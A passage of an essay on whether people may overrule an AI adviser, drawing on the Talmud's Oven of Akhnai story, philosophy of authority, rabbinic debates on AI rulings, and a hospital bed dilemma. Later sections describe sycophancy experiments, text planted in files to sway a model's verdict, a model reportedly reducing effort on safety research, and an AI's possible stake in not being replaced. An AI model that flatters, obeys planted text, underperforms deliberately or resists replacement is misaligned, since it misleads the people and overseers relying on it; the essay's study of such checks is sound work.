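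The weak point is how the sages found the grant. Reading a verse about how close the commandment is as a rule that heaven has no say takes a bold interpretation, and the right to interpret is what Rabbi Joshua needed to prove. Levisohn, in *Rereading the Story of the Oven of Akhnai*, credits Boyarin with noticing that Rabbi Joshua's reply is itself an example of the freedom he claims. Rabbi Jeremiah's verse has a similar problem. In the main translation on Sefaria's page, Exodus 23:2 warns against following a crowd into wrongdoing, and only an alternative translation ends with an instruction to incline after the majority.

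Boyarin accepts this. On his reading, Rabbi Joshua creates the Oral Torah, the tradition of rabbinic interpretation, in the act of claiming it. One objection is that any group could award itself power this way. Within the story, God answers the objection by smiling at his defeat, because the Torah's author is then confirming the sages' reading of his text. This news does come from heaven, through Elijah, but God is now acknowledging a gift rather than ruling on an oven, and he can do that without taking the gift back.

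Some scholars doubt that the rabbis were as sure of themselves as this suggests. Sefaria's *The Oven of Akhnai and the Anxiety of Rabbinic Authority* summarises the work of Christine Hayes, who sees the rabbis of the Talmud as anxious about how far their authority reached, while others have seen them as bold.

Levisohn thinks the grant came with conditions. The Talmud records no rebuttal of Rabbi Eliezer's arguments, and Levisohn concludes that the sages refused to engage with him. In his view, their right to interpret did not include a right to reject an interpretation without good reason, and they lost their authority when they stopped arguing. He may be reading too much into the missing rebuttals, since a short story can leave them out. But the principle is sensible for anybody who decides on behalf of others. The hospital gave its committee the right to deliberate and then vote, and members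 who voted without looking at the case would have a poor claim to that right.

### The argument from the stronger case

Rabbinic argument often moves from a harder case to an easier one, a form called *kal va-chomer* in Hebrew. Samuel's use of the story has this form and can be set out in four steps.

1. God wrote the law and rules over the people who live under it.
2. The sages nevertheless had the right to overrule God's opinion of the oven.
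3. An AI neither wrote the norms it applies nor rules over anyone.
4. Therefore people may overrule an AI at least as easily.

*AI for Halacha* (Mann 2026), a rabbi's answer to a reader's question, applies this reasoning to Jewish law. Mann allows that machines might someday surpass people in memory, analysis and application of Halakha, and he would trust them to report law that is already clear. But he says a new question or a dilemma needs a ruling, and Deuteronomy 17 gives human scholars the authority to make it. He adds that their process "outweighs even a divine omen", and cites the oven story.

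The four steps are unconvincing because the sages' right to overrule God came from God. Similarly, the tenant can refuse to let her landlord in without notice because the lease gives her that right. It doesn't follow that she can refuse even more readily to let in a firefighter, who has no claim to the building, because the firefighter's reason for coming in has nothing to do with who owns it. No AI has granted anyone anything, so people have no promise to hold it to.

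The AI did not write the norms, but that does not give it less authority than the voice either. God had two claims on the sages' obedience, because he had made the law and he knew what it meant. Once he had given up his rights as author, the voice could offer only better knowledge, and the sages could cite the grant as their reason for ignoring even that. A superhuman adviser also has better knowledge, but the people it advises have no grant that entitles them to ignore it.

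Mann could reply that the grant not only limits God but also specifies who decides, which excludes everyone else, including a machine. That is a good reply within Halakha, but the argument then rests entirely on the grant, and the comparison with God only makes the point more vivid. Outside Halakha, the reply helps people who have a similar grant. The hospital's rules are one, and under them the AI has no vote tonight. But the rules don't establish that the hospital was right to write them that way, and a family that consults an AI about whether to keep a dying parent on a ventilator may have no such rules.

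### The company behind the adviser

Saying that an AI did not write its norms leaves out that a company did. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic gave its own official decision-making the final say when the parties Claude answers to disagree about safety. It explained that it has this priority because laws and norms currently make it responsible for the model, not because it has any special wisdom. If Claude comes to see further than people do, Anthropic wants it to persuade them by legitimate argument. The company also committed to working with Claude on revising the norms, so a model may yet help write them. In the 2025 versions of its comparable document, the Model Spec, OpenAI ranked instructions in a chain of command with its own rules at the top, and told models not to make themselves enforcers of morality.

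Anthropic thus defends its last word much as the sages defended theirs, by appealing to who holds responsibility rather than who knows best. But hospital patients never gave the company that role. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that while people remain uncertain which norms are correct, nobody can justify an AI's norms to them by proving those norms right. The democratic proposal is to justify the norms politically, by giving everyone they affect a say in them. Until that happens, a company whose model advises a thousand hospitals has some power over patients who did not choose it, even if the company introduces no bias. A committee that can reject the model's advice limits that power. This gives human override a justification that the sages did not need, since nobody in their story thinks a third party wrote heaven's opinions.

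### Raz on why the better adviser might have authority

Limiting a company's power is a reason to keep a human veto, but it doesn't show that people have a right to decide even when the advice is good. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a general account of where such rights come from, which he called the service conception. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which applies several theories of authority to superintelligent machines, summarises his view that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people comply with reasons that already apply to them. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, one party normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with those reasons by following the first's directives than by trying to work out alone what the reasons require.

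*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on law-making and generative AI, pairs that thesis with two other ideas. The independence condition keeps authority out of matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. Pre-emption means that a legitimate directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than being one more reason to weigh.

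Nothing here supports a human right of refusal. The reasons that apply to the committee are the two patients' claims to the bed. Going by the record, the committee would serve those claims better by following the AI than by following its own judgment. The independence condition doesn't change this, because giving the bed to the right patient matters more than letting seven committee members make up their own minds. So the AI seems to have authority over the committee.

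That conclusion suggests that the thesis makes authority too easy to acquire. Suppose a man's neighbour is better with money than he is. He would be wise to follow her tips about his savings, but if he ignores them, he only loses money. He doesn't defy her, because she has no right to his obedience.

Raz's answer, as *The Death of the Legal Author* explains, is that an authority must be capable of claiming legitimate authority and of acting as one, which requires communicating directives that people can identify without weighing all the reasons again. The neighbour and the hospital's AI offer advice and claim no authority. This answer protects the committee for now, but the hospital could turn the AI's verdicts into directives by changing one rule, and on Raz's view the AI's better record is a reason to do so.

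*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* also reads Raz as restricting the thesis to cases where people can still judge independently how well the authority is doing. A machine far beyond human understanding might therefore fail to qualify, however good it was. The hospital's AI is an easier case because reviewers scored its verdicts, although their scores depended on their own moral views. Raz's limit would give people a right to refuse an adviser they cannot check, but not one they have checked and found better than themselves.

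### Estlund on experts and bosses

The political philosopher David Estlund denies that knowledge confers authority. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes what he calls the expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of thinking that knowing better gives someone the right to rule. A doctor may know that her neighbour ought to stop smoking, but she can't order him to. Similarly, an AI could produce better policies than any parliament and still have no right to govern.

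Ben could accept all of this and still complain that he should have had the bed. He cites the AI as evidence for that, not as the committee's boss. Estlund's point defeats the AI's claim to rule, but it doesn't entitle anyone else to choose wrongly. It also applies to the committee, since being human does not make its seven members the bosses of Anna and Ben.

However, someone has to decide, and if knowledge doesn't determine who, something else must. If the rule were that the wisest person decides, people would then argue about who is wisest. They can more easily agree on what the hospital's rules are and how the vote went. This is a fair defence of giving some human body the final say, but it doesn't settle how that body should vote after hearing from a better judge.

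The same paper takes a related test from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate law must come from discussion among free and equal citizens. A norm that a superintelligence imposes from outside that discussion fails the test even if its content is excellent, so people have a reason to resist it. But the test gives them no reason to ignore an AI's arguments, because committee members who hear an argument from an AI, discuss it and change their minds have done the discussing themselves.

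Philosophers disagree about whether being right can ever supply the missing authority. Seth Lazar denies that it can in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), arguing that even power used wisely and for good ends threatens people's equality and collective self-determination if whoever uses it lacks proper authority. By contrast, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* argues that if people were certain what they had most reason to do, that certainty would justify demanding it of them, so the democratic argument depends on moral uncertainty.

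This disagreement matters more as advisers improve. If authority can come from being right, every gain in moral knowledge weakens the case for leaving decisions to people. In Lazar's view, such gains don't weaken it. He has the stronger argument when the decision concerns a person's own life. A guardian who always chose correctly for a grown woman would still wrong her by never letting her choose. The committee's decision about the bed is different, because its members are not choosing about their own lives.

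Lazar also discusses a case that seems to favour the machine. A patient choosing between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that works better for unknown reasons would take the second. He points out that researchers can measure such treatments in controlled trials, and that patients have good reason to trust their doctors, partly because both want the patient to recover. Neither point applies to the last bed, because no trial can measure whether Ben ought to have had it, and Ben's and Anna's interests conflict.

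### The people who live with the decision and answer for it

A third proposal gives the decision to those who have to live under it and answer for it. Much of the argument comes from Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024). He argues that people stay free by collectively having power over those who have power over them as individuals. A community is not governing itself if those who exercise power have no authority to do so, even when it likes the results.

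Applied strictly, this principle takes the decision away from the committee. Its members will go home tomorrow whichever way they vote, while Anna and Ben will live or die by the result. Neither patient can decide fairly, so the natural substitute is everyone who might someday need a bed there, since they don't know which side of a future dispute they would be on. If they trusted the reviewers, they might well prefer the AI, which had made half as many mistakes as the committee.

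A defender of the principle can welcome that result. If future patients chose the AI, they would be granting it the authority to decide, and they could take that authority back. They would keep control over who decides, and no particular committee would get a right to overrule good advice for its own sake. This is the closest secular parallel to the grant of authority in the oven story, with the public in the place of God.

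The other half of the principle is responsibility for what happens. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), the American rabbi Daniel Nevins quotes another passage from Bava Metzia, on who is liable when one person sends another to do wrong. Rav Sama says that the sender is not liable if the agent could have refused. A courtyard can't refuse what people put in it, so the person behind the act is liable. Nevins applies the idea to a smart appliance, which can neither turn down a task nor pay a fine. If an AI adviser is similar, the people who act on its advice can't pass the blame to it.

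People can answer for a decision only if they could have made a different one, so they need a real power to refuse the AI's advice. A committee that had to ratify whatever the AI said would have no more choice than a courtyard. But responsibility also counts against using this power carelessly, because people who have to answer for the result should want the best advice they can get, and they would also have to answer for ignoring it.

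Of the three proposals, this one best supports the human right to decide, because it doesn't depend on people being better judges than the machine. But it gives people less authority than the sages claimed. The sages could say that God wanted them to follow their own ruling even when it was mistaken, whereas the committee can say only that it holds the decision on behalf of the patients, which gives it a reason to decide correctly.

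### Advice and command

Raz's critics and defenders both rely on a distinction between advice and command, which also matters for the parallel. *The Death of the Legal Author* explains that a practical authority gives people reasons for action, while a theoretical authority gives them reasons for belief. When a sergeant orders a soldier to halt, the order is itself a reason to halt. When a guide says that the bridge ahead is rotten, the soldier has a reason to believe that it is unsafe, and his wish to stay alive then gives him a reason to keep off it.

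The heavenly voice is hard to classify as either information or a command. It asked a question and stated a fact about the law, which sounds like information. But it spoke for the lawgiver, and a lawgiver who tells a court what the law is expects the court to apply it. David Luban, in *The Coiled Serpent of Argument*, compares the sages the voice addressed to a panel of appeal judges whose debate produces edicts that bind the community. When Rabbi Eliezer would not submit, they excommunicated him. Rabbi Joshua therefore set aside the lawgiver's stated will in a ruling that others had to obey.

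The hospital's AI has given the committee evidence about what to do, but it has no authority over the committee. Members who vote against its advice therefore disobey nobody and owe the AI no justification, though they still owe Ben one. Similarly, a doctor who ignores a pharmacist's warning that a dose is dangerous may wrong the patient, even though he doesn't wrong the pharmacist.

For the same reason, overruling an AI proves less than the sages' refusal did. Their refusal, if it was justified, showed that a court may defy its own sovereign. A committee that rejects an AI's advice shows only that it was free to do so, which nobody disputed. Citing Rabbi Joshua doesn't show that the committee had a good reason.

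Some AI systems already describe themselves only as advisers. In *The Robot Rabbi*, Brand reports asking ChatGPT to be his rabbi and rule on his questions. It replied that it could gather sources and present opinions, but that a competent human authority was responsible for any ruling. Sefaria likewise states in its policy that its AI content is for learning and does not replace rabbis. These disclaimers don't determine how people will treat the advice. Suppose the hospital required a written defence only for votes against the AI. On a busy night, the advice would begin to work like a command, though nobody had given the AI any authority.

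### AI rulings in Halakha

Rabbis have been arguing about this distinction in practice, because it isn't obvious whether a halakhic ruling is advice or a command. Michael Abraham thinks that today it is nearly always advice. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, he distinguishes the formal authority of the Sanhedrin, the ancient high court, from the authority of a modern decisor, which rests only on expertise. In Abraham's view, people have no duty to obey a decisor and rely on him because he is probably right. If a machine becomes as likely to be right, Abraham sees no obstacle in principle to relying on it. He suggests testing machines on the exams for ordaining rabbis. He allows that a Sanhedrin of thinking machines, with power to bind people, might be different.

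On that view, the oven story has little to do with most questions people might ask an AI. The sages were acting as a court, whereas someone who asks a machine whether a pot is kosher is consulting an expert. In *Halakhic Ruling by AI*, a reader asked Abraham whether a rabbinical court would count a machine's opinion as one of its votes, and assumed it would not. Abraham did not address the point, but his distinction would let him agree with the reader about the court and still allow the machine to advise.

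Abraham was responding in part to Yaakov Ariel, an Israeli rabbi who says that only human thought can decide Halakha. Ariel quotes another authority, Menashe Klein, who would rather have a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake than by a computer that made none. Abraham calls this absurd, and he is right if the purpose of checking is to find errors. Klein's preference makes sense only if human checking has value in itself, much as Heller valued human reasoning for its own sake.

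Yuval Cherlow, also an Israeli rabbi, asked about a machine that never errs. He argued that Halakha restricts who may be a judge, that a good decisor fits the ruling to the person, and that people who bring a question often want a relationship with a rabbi. Abraham answers that the restrictions apply to formal courts, and that people who want a rabbi's company can go to a rabbi. He thinks a decisor should set out the options and the drawbacks of each and let the questioner choose, rather than fit the ruling to the person. He concedes that the rabbi of a local community has formal authority. That authority comes from the community's consent, and Abraham says a community could appoint a cattle herder. By the same reasoning, it could presumably appoint a machine.

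Abraham later added a reason why the less learned person should sometimes decide. In *Man and Machine—May the Lord Save*, he imagines a young rabbi whose community is debating the role of women in the synagogue. The rabbi consults his old teacher, who knows more law but lives in a different world. Abraham says that the teacher may advise, but the student has to decide, because only he knows the situation firsthand. This could support a human override wherever people understand something that the machine can't. But the argument rests on what people know rather than on their standing to decide, and Abraham doubts that it will exclude machines permanently. He thinks an AI that reached the right result without empathy would do just as well.

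Gil Student, an American rabbi, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Can AI ever replace a posek?* (2025; a *posek* is a halakhic decisor). He is not persuaded by the common argument that God helps a human decisor reach the right answer and would not help a machine. If God gives this help for the questioner's sake, Student replies, he could give it through an AI as well. Student argues instead that an AI lacks the standing to rule. It may look up an existing ruling, but it may not make a new one. When a rabbi rules that a chicken isn't kosher, he changes its religious status for the person who asked, and another rabbi can't simply permit it. Student regards this as a religious act that only members of the covenant can perform. He reasons that if a learned gentile can't perform it, an AI certainly can't.

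Making AI more accurate would not answer Student's objection, because his objection isn't about accuracy. He also doesn't want people to ignore what machines produce. In another column, Student (2025) would accept a book of Torah written by an AI, even one with new ideas, provided that senior scholars review it.

The law professor and rabbi Michael Broyde thinks the covenant problem may have a technical solution. The strictest kind of matzah, the unleavened bread of Passover, must be made with religious intent, and when a machine makes it, authorities attribute the intent to the operator. In *AI and Jewish Law*, Broyde suggests treating AI rulings the same way if AI proves accurate. This works best when the operator understands and endorses the ruling. If she only presses a button, she seems to contribute nothing more than her membership of the covenant.

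Broyde is more sympathetic to David Cohen, a rabbi who says that a decisor must take religious responsibility for his ruling and give an answer that suits the person who asked. He also disagrees with leaving the final choice to the questioner. Jewish law sometimes lets people rely on a minority opinion in a time of need, and Broyde doesn't want them to judge how great their own need is, since nobody should be a judge in his own case. The hospital keeps Anna and Ben out of the vote for the same reason. Broyde says that whether an AI can issue rulings depends on what one thinks a ruling is. If ruling only means applying settled rules to settled facts, a machine will eventually be able to do it, but if it also takes judgment about people and communities, the machine has much further to go.

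Nevins asks what machines may do, not whether an AI may issue halakhic rulings. The law committee of Conservative Judaism approved his conclusions by eighteen votes to none. He holds that only human beings have the right and the responsibility to make life-and-death decisions, including in medicine. His reason is that a machine can't feel responsible, fear failure or love, however well it calculates. He makes an exception only for emergencies in which the delay of consulting a person would put lives at risk.

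Nevins's rule applies to the last bed because there is an hour to spare, so a person has to choose between Anna and Ben. But Nevins also reports an argument from his colleague Yoni Brafman that counts against ignoring the AI. If machines came to act with greater moral consistency than people, using them might be obligatory and not merely allowed. The two positions are compatible if the committee has to make the decision itself and also has to take the AI's advice seriously.

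## Checking whether someone has steered the advice

If the committee has to take the AI's advice seriously, it also has to ask whether anyone has interfered with it. Someone steers an adviser when they change its verdict using something that has no bearing on whether the verdict is right. A member who tells the AI that Anna has no relatives nearby may change its answer, but she isn't steering it, because that fact matters to the decision. If she mentions that the hospital's director is fond of Anna and the answer changes, she has steered it, perhaps without meaning to. Steering pushes verdicts in a particular direction, unlike the unplanned instability that van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured, which scatters them.

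Nobody in the oven story suspects that an outsider has tampered with the heavenly voice. Even the Tosafists, who thought it might have spoken to save Rabbi Eliezer's honour, attributed that motive to heaven. But elsewhere Jewish authorities worried a good deal about who or what was behind a message.

### Dreams, demons and a rival wife

Jacob of Marvège called his book of answers from dreams *Responsa from Heaven*. Horowitz writes in *Jacob of Marvège* that Jacob sought the answers through seclusion, prayer and reciting divine names, and that one dates from 1203. Hidabroot's *Rabbi Yaakov's Divine Ruling* describes how he asked whether women may say the blessings over the palm branch and the ram's horn, rituals that the law does not require of them. The reply quoted God's advice to Abraham about Sarah, "Listen to her voice." Jacob seems to have known that answers received this way could be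 wrong, because in one prayer he asked God to command the angels to give "a true and correct reply".

According to Bednarsh, Ovadia Yosef held that such dreams were only the dreamer's own thoughts. Hidabroot gives a milder account, in which Yosef treated the answers like any other rabbi's opinions and gave them no extra weight because of their source. On either account, a man who receives his own view as heaven's answer has gained no independent support for it.

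The Talmud had already ruled that dreams make no difference to the law. In a case included in Sefaria's *Halachic Significance of Dreams*, a man could not find the money his father had left him. Someone in a dream told him the amount and the hiding place, and said the money was second tithe, which has religious restrictions on its use. He found that exact sum there, but the sages still let him spend it freely.

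The Tashbetz, a medieval collection of legal answers that Sefaria also quotes, explains that some dreams are true and some are false, and nobody can tell which are which. So the money keeps the status it had before the dream. But a man who dreams that he has come under a ban should ask ten people to release him from it, since the ban is real if an angel brought the dream and void if a demon did. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful messenger when there is a safe default or an easy precaution. The hospital has neither, because one patient will probably die whatever the committee decides.

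The fear of demons is most vivid in a discussion of missing husbands in tractate Yevamot, leaf 122a. A wife whose husband has disappeared cannot remarry until a court accepts that he is dead. The passage in Sefaria's *Ze Kollel Yevamot 122a Yonatan the demon expert* allows the court to rely on a disembodied voice, or *bat kol*. The oven story uses the same Hebrew term, but here the voice reports a death and doesn't rule on the law. People once heard someone on a hilltop announce that a certain man had died. They went to look and found nobody, and the court let the widow remarry.

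The Talmud objects that the speaker might have been a demon. One sage answers that the witnesses saw a human form, but demons look human too. The witnesses also saw a shadow, which demons have, and the shadow of a shadow, which demons lack. Rabbi Hanina had learned this from Yonatan, whom the translation calls a demon expert, although the Aramaic could also mean that Yonatan was a demon. If he was, the test for demons relied on a demon's testimony, much as a committee would rely on an AI's own testimony if it asked the AI whether anybody had tampered with it.

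The Talmud then raises the possibility that a rival wife of the same man called out and ran away, hoping that the woman would disgrace herself by remarrying while her husband was alive. It answers that courts do not raise many suspicions in a time of danger, and that this case was similar because no witnesses could be found. The judges did consider where a voice came from. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Yevamot.16.6*, they need to have seen a man's shadow if the voice came from a field, but not if it came from a town. A later code forbids relying on a voice from a field, a cistern or a ruin, where demons are common.

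So both the voice's message and the AI's can be corrupted, but they differ in how many parties can interfere and how easily. The rabbis feared a demon, a jealous wife and the dreamer's own mind. An AI's verdict can be influenced by the person asking, the company that trains or instructs the model, outsiders who plant text for it to read, and aims the model itself has acquired.

### Steering by the person who asks

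People often steer an AI's advice by accident, because AI models tend to give the answers people want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. This resembles the problem Yosef saw in dreams, since the questioner hears his own opinion from what sounds like an independent source.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) measured moral sycophancy by asking models about the same quarrel from both sides. They took 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, all by writers whom the forum's readers had cleared, and paired each post with a version told from the other person's side. The models could answer only that the writer was at fault or was not. They counted a model as morally sycophantic when it cleared both writers. In spring 2026 they tested four models, both in the consumer apps and through the APIs that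 software developers use.

| Model | Cleared both sides, developer connection | Cleared both sides, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Some of these cases may not be flattery, because a model might have judged that neither person did wrong, and the two permitted answers gave it no other way to express that. But that can't easily explain why the same model cleared both people much more often through one route than through the other. In the apps most people use, three of the four models cleared both people in more than a third of cases.

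People can also pressure an AI by telling it what others think. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models can tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers, and took the correct moral answers from an existing benchmark. They then asked again, adding without argument that experts or most people favoured one answer. They used three strengths of wording and three ways of prompting the models, and collected 972,000 responses.

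With the strongest wording, pressure towards the correct answer fixed 40.2% of the models' factual mistakes, and pressure towards the wrong one overturned 31.8% of their correct factual answers. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Models that knew more facts resisted misleading pressure better on factual questions, but not on moral ones. High confidence didn't protect answers much either. Among answers the models had been more than 90% confident in, misleading pressure overturned 41.2% of the correct moral ones and 19.3% of the correct factual ones.

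Kim and Flanigan conclude that models don't distinguish between moral pressure in different directions, but the models' low initial accuracy makes the near-tie between the two conditions less surprising. Before any pressure, they matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. In both conditions, the pressure went against the answer the model had just given. If its correct answers were no better founded than its wrong ones, it had no reason to defend them more strongly. The experiment therefore shows that a bare claim about other people's opinions can overturn many moral answers, but not how an adviser with a good moral record would respond.

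The models were also older, and their results varied widely. GPT-4o gave up 13.1% of its correct moral answers under misleading pressure, while the smaller GPT-4o mini gave up 68.2%. The hospital would have to test its own model to see which it resembles.

### Steering by the company

A company can change the advice a model gives to every user at once, even if it has no opinion about any particular case. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said the new version had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had started training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and thought that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Someone who asked whether to cut off her brother could have got different advice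 after the update than she would have got about the same situation a week earlier.

The gap between apps and developer connections suggests the same thing. A company adds instructions and other features to a model before the public sees it. Klem and Peters suspect that some of these make the model more agreeable, but they could not determine which ones.

Choices made earlier in training matter as well. Researchers commonly blame sycophancy on the preference stage, in which models learn from human preferences between answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of their training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before the preference stage, when the models had learned only from general text and example conversations, they already scored at least 92% of what they scored after it. The preference stage raised the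 score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Yang and colleagues infer that developers' choice of training text may be more to blame than users' taste for flattery. Their result is compatible with OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, because a training stage that usually does little harm can still do a lot of damage when a company changes it badly. The result also suggests that a company can steer a model without anyone there deciding to. None of this evidence shows a company deliberately changing a model's moral verdicts for its own benefit, though a company could presumably do so by the same means.

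### Planted text and the model's own aims

The hospital's AI reads the patients' files, which may include letters and notes from people outside the hospital. Somebody who wants Anna or Ben to get the bed could add text meant to influence the AI rather than the doctors, who might never notice it.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) shows experimentally that false text can have this kind of effect. Eight models answered 78 moral dilemmas, then were given each one again with a line attributing a different answer to someone. GPT-4o switched to the planted answer in 91% of trials when the line attributed it to GPT-4o itself, 44% when the line named the user and 17% when it named another AI. Five mostly newer models were more resistant, switching to an answer falsely attributed to them in 12% to 42% of trials. When the researchers then argued for the original answer, most models kept the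 planted one in a quarter to a half of the cases where they had adopted it.

These figures show that a verdict can depend on a false statement with no moral content, so the hospital should know what its AI has read. Wang and Koch planted the text themselves, so the figures don't measure how often outsiders try this or how often they succeed.

The model's own aims are the hardest source of steering to study. Training can leave a model with tendencies its developer did not intend, and these may affect its advice. The nearest example so far is GPT-6 Astra's reduced effort on AI safety research. Those tasks were technical, though, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model was following a strategy.

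An AI has no obvious stake in whether Anna or Ben gets the bed, but it might have one in whether the hospital replaces it or makes its advice binding. A good record of advice about beds would be poor evidence that its advice on those questions was impartial, so the hospital would do better to decide them without it.

### Checks the committee can make tonight

The committee cannot look inside the model, but it can change the model's input and compare the answers. It should ask each question in a new conversation, so that the input does not include the AI's previous answers.

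| Check | What failure looks like | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the case as Anna's family would, then as Ben's would, with the same facts | The AI gives the bed to whichever family is asking | A bias that favours the same patient both times |
| Remove the names, the vote and any sign of what the committee wants | The verdict changes | Hints in the way someone has worded the facts |
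| Ask whether it would be wrong to choose Anna, then whether it would be wrong to choose Ben | The AI answers yes to both | A bias that doesn't depend on the question |
| Replace outside letters and notes with a plain list of facts that a member has checked | The verdict changes although the relevant facts are the same | False entries in the hospital's own records |
| Ask models from different companies separately | The models disagree | Mistakes that the models have in common |
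| Keep the exact version, the means of access, and every question and answer, and repeat some old cases after each update | The new version decides old cases differently | Steering that was present from the start |

Removing the committee's view works better than telling the AI to ignore it. When Kim and Flanigan told models to judge independently of what others think, misleading pressure overturned 16.3% of correct moral answers, down from 37.1%, but helpful pressure also corrected fewer mistakes, 17.2% instead of 36.8%. Asking models to reason before answering made them easier to sway in both directions, raising both figures to about 51%. In a sample of moral cases where a model had given in, the pressure had usually affected the reasoning itself, so a committee member who read it would have found an argument for the wrong answer and no sign of the right one.

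A model's answer can change simply because it is replying to a user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of people's actions and opinions with what the models told those people. The replies to users were more agreeable or more non-committal. The committee should therefore describe the patients as a case to assess, without suggesting that it has already made a decision and hopes to have it confirmed.

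It also matters who wrote the question. Suppose the AI had been told that the committee voted five to two for Anna. Sycophancy would have pushed it to agree, so its answer for Ben is more credible than an answer for Anna would have been. But if one of the two members who voted for Ben wrote the question, sycophancy could also explain the answer. If the committee has kept the exact wording, it can check whether the wording steered the AI by having someone who doesn't know about the vote rewrite the question, then asking the AI again.

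Recording the model version matters because companies replace models without asking their users. On May 5, 2026, in the middle of Klem and Peters' study, OpenAI changed the default model in ChatGPT from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. The researchers noticed and set their software to keep selecting the old one. A hospital that used the default would have started getting its advice from the new model.

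An AI's verdict that stays the same however the question is worded could still reflect a consistent bias, such as undervaluing parents. Only comparing it with another judge's verdict could reveal that bias, which is why someone might want to ask several AIs.

### Why agreement among models proves little

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, and each question has two possible answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right in 81 cases out of 82, or almost 99%.

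Now suppose that something in the training text they share misleads both models on 8% of questions, and that they err independently on the rest. Each is still right 90% of the time. But both are now wrong on about 8% of questions and both right on about 88%, so when they agree, they are right only about 92% of the time. The second model's agreement therefore adds two percentage points of confidence, instead of the nine it would add if all their errors were independent.

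Nobody at the hospital will know the real overlap, but there is reason to expect some because developers train their models on much of the same public writing. All three model families that Yang and colleagues tested already scored well above zero on every measure of sycophancy after training on general text alone. Models from different companies could therefore flatter the same member in the same way, and their agreement would partly reflect how clearly she had revealed what she wanted.

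Agreement means even less when the models see each other's answers. Wang and Koch put a model in a discussion with three others that argued for assigned positions. When all three opposed it, the probability of its original answer fell below half in 41.5% of trials for the more capable models and 91.5% for the less capable ones. The more capable models were much less likely to lose confidence when they had one ally against two opponents. All four models in each discussion were copies of the same model, so models from different companies might behave differently. The committee can avoid the problem by collecting each model's verdict before any of them sees another's.

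A rabbi in Sefaria's collection on dreams used the same kind of comparison to question a dream of Ephraim of Regensburg, an earlier German Tosafist. Ephraim had permitted a fish that sheds its scales when it leaves the water. He then dreamed that an old man offered him a platter of forbidden sea creatures and said they were as kosher as what he had permitted that day. He never ate the fish again. The later rabbi asked why the dream had not also come to the other great scholars who permitted the fish. Heaven would have had no obvious reason to correct only one of the people making the same mistake.

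Disagreement among models is more useful, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. If three models from different companies choose Ben and a fourth chooses Anna, the committee should ask the fourth why it chose Anna and see whether the others change their answers when given that reason, rather than simply count votes.

### Whether steering justifies a human override

People can refuse steered advice without claiming to be wiser than the adviser. A patient who knows nothing about surgery may reject a brilliant surgeon's recommendation after learning that the implant's maker pays the surgeon. Similarly, the committee can accept that the AI usually has better judgment than it does and still set aside an answer that changed when somebody mentioned the vote, because it doubts that this answer was the AI's best judgment.

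This is a better reason than most of those the commentators gave the sages, because it doesn't depend on a divine grant or on human reasoning having special value. But it has to rest on evidence, since anyone can say that somebody might have interfered with a verdict they dislike. The judges in Yevamot took demons and rival wives seriously and still let the woman remarry, when refusing could have left her tied to a dead man for the rest of her life. The committee's suspicion would likewise harm Ben. The members should be able to name a check that the AI failed, or an important one that they couldn't make.

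A failed check doesn't show that Anna should have the bed. If the AI chose Ben only because of how someone asked, its answer is no evidence for either of them. The committee should fix the question and ask again, and decide without the AI only if the answers remain unstable.

The main objection to this defence of human override is that people can be steered too. A committee member may know Ben's brother, have passed Anna's children in the corridor, or want to please the director. The experiments on moral advice also found that people tend to follow a recommendation whether or not it comes with good reasons. In one respect the AI is easier to check than the committee, because it can answer the same question twenty times with the details changed, while a member can't forget Anna's name and vote again.

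Anyone who can influence the committee can also exploit its power to refuse the AI's advice. Suppose the hospital's director privately wants Anna to have the bed. If the AI's verdict were final, he would have to interfere with the model or its files. Since the committee can overrule the AI, he only has to keep the support of four of the five members who already agree with him. A human override therefore protects patients from whoever controls the AI, but it also gives whoever controls the committee a way to steer the decision. It offers little protection against an AI persuasive enough to change the members' minds.

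However, steering an AI can do far more damage. The director can affect one bed, while someone who alters a model that a thousand hospitals consult can affect all of their decisions on the same night, and the other copies of the model will not flag the problem. The committees may make more mistakes in total, but they are unlikely to all make the same one for the same reason. This is a strong argument for letting every hospital keep the power to refuse, but not for using that power against Ben when the AI has passed every check.

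A hospital can make the power harder to abuse by requiring members to state in writing which check failed before they overrule the AI, and by having people who know neither verdict review a sample of the cases. It should also ask for written reasons from members who follow the AI, so that neither choice takes more paperwork. The director could still pressure the committee, but its members would have to sign a reason that someone else could test.

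## Deciding whether to overrule the advice, with a worked example

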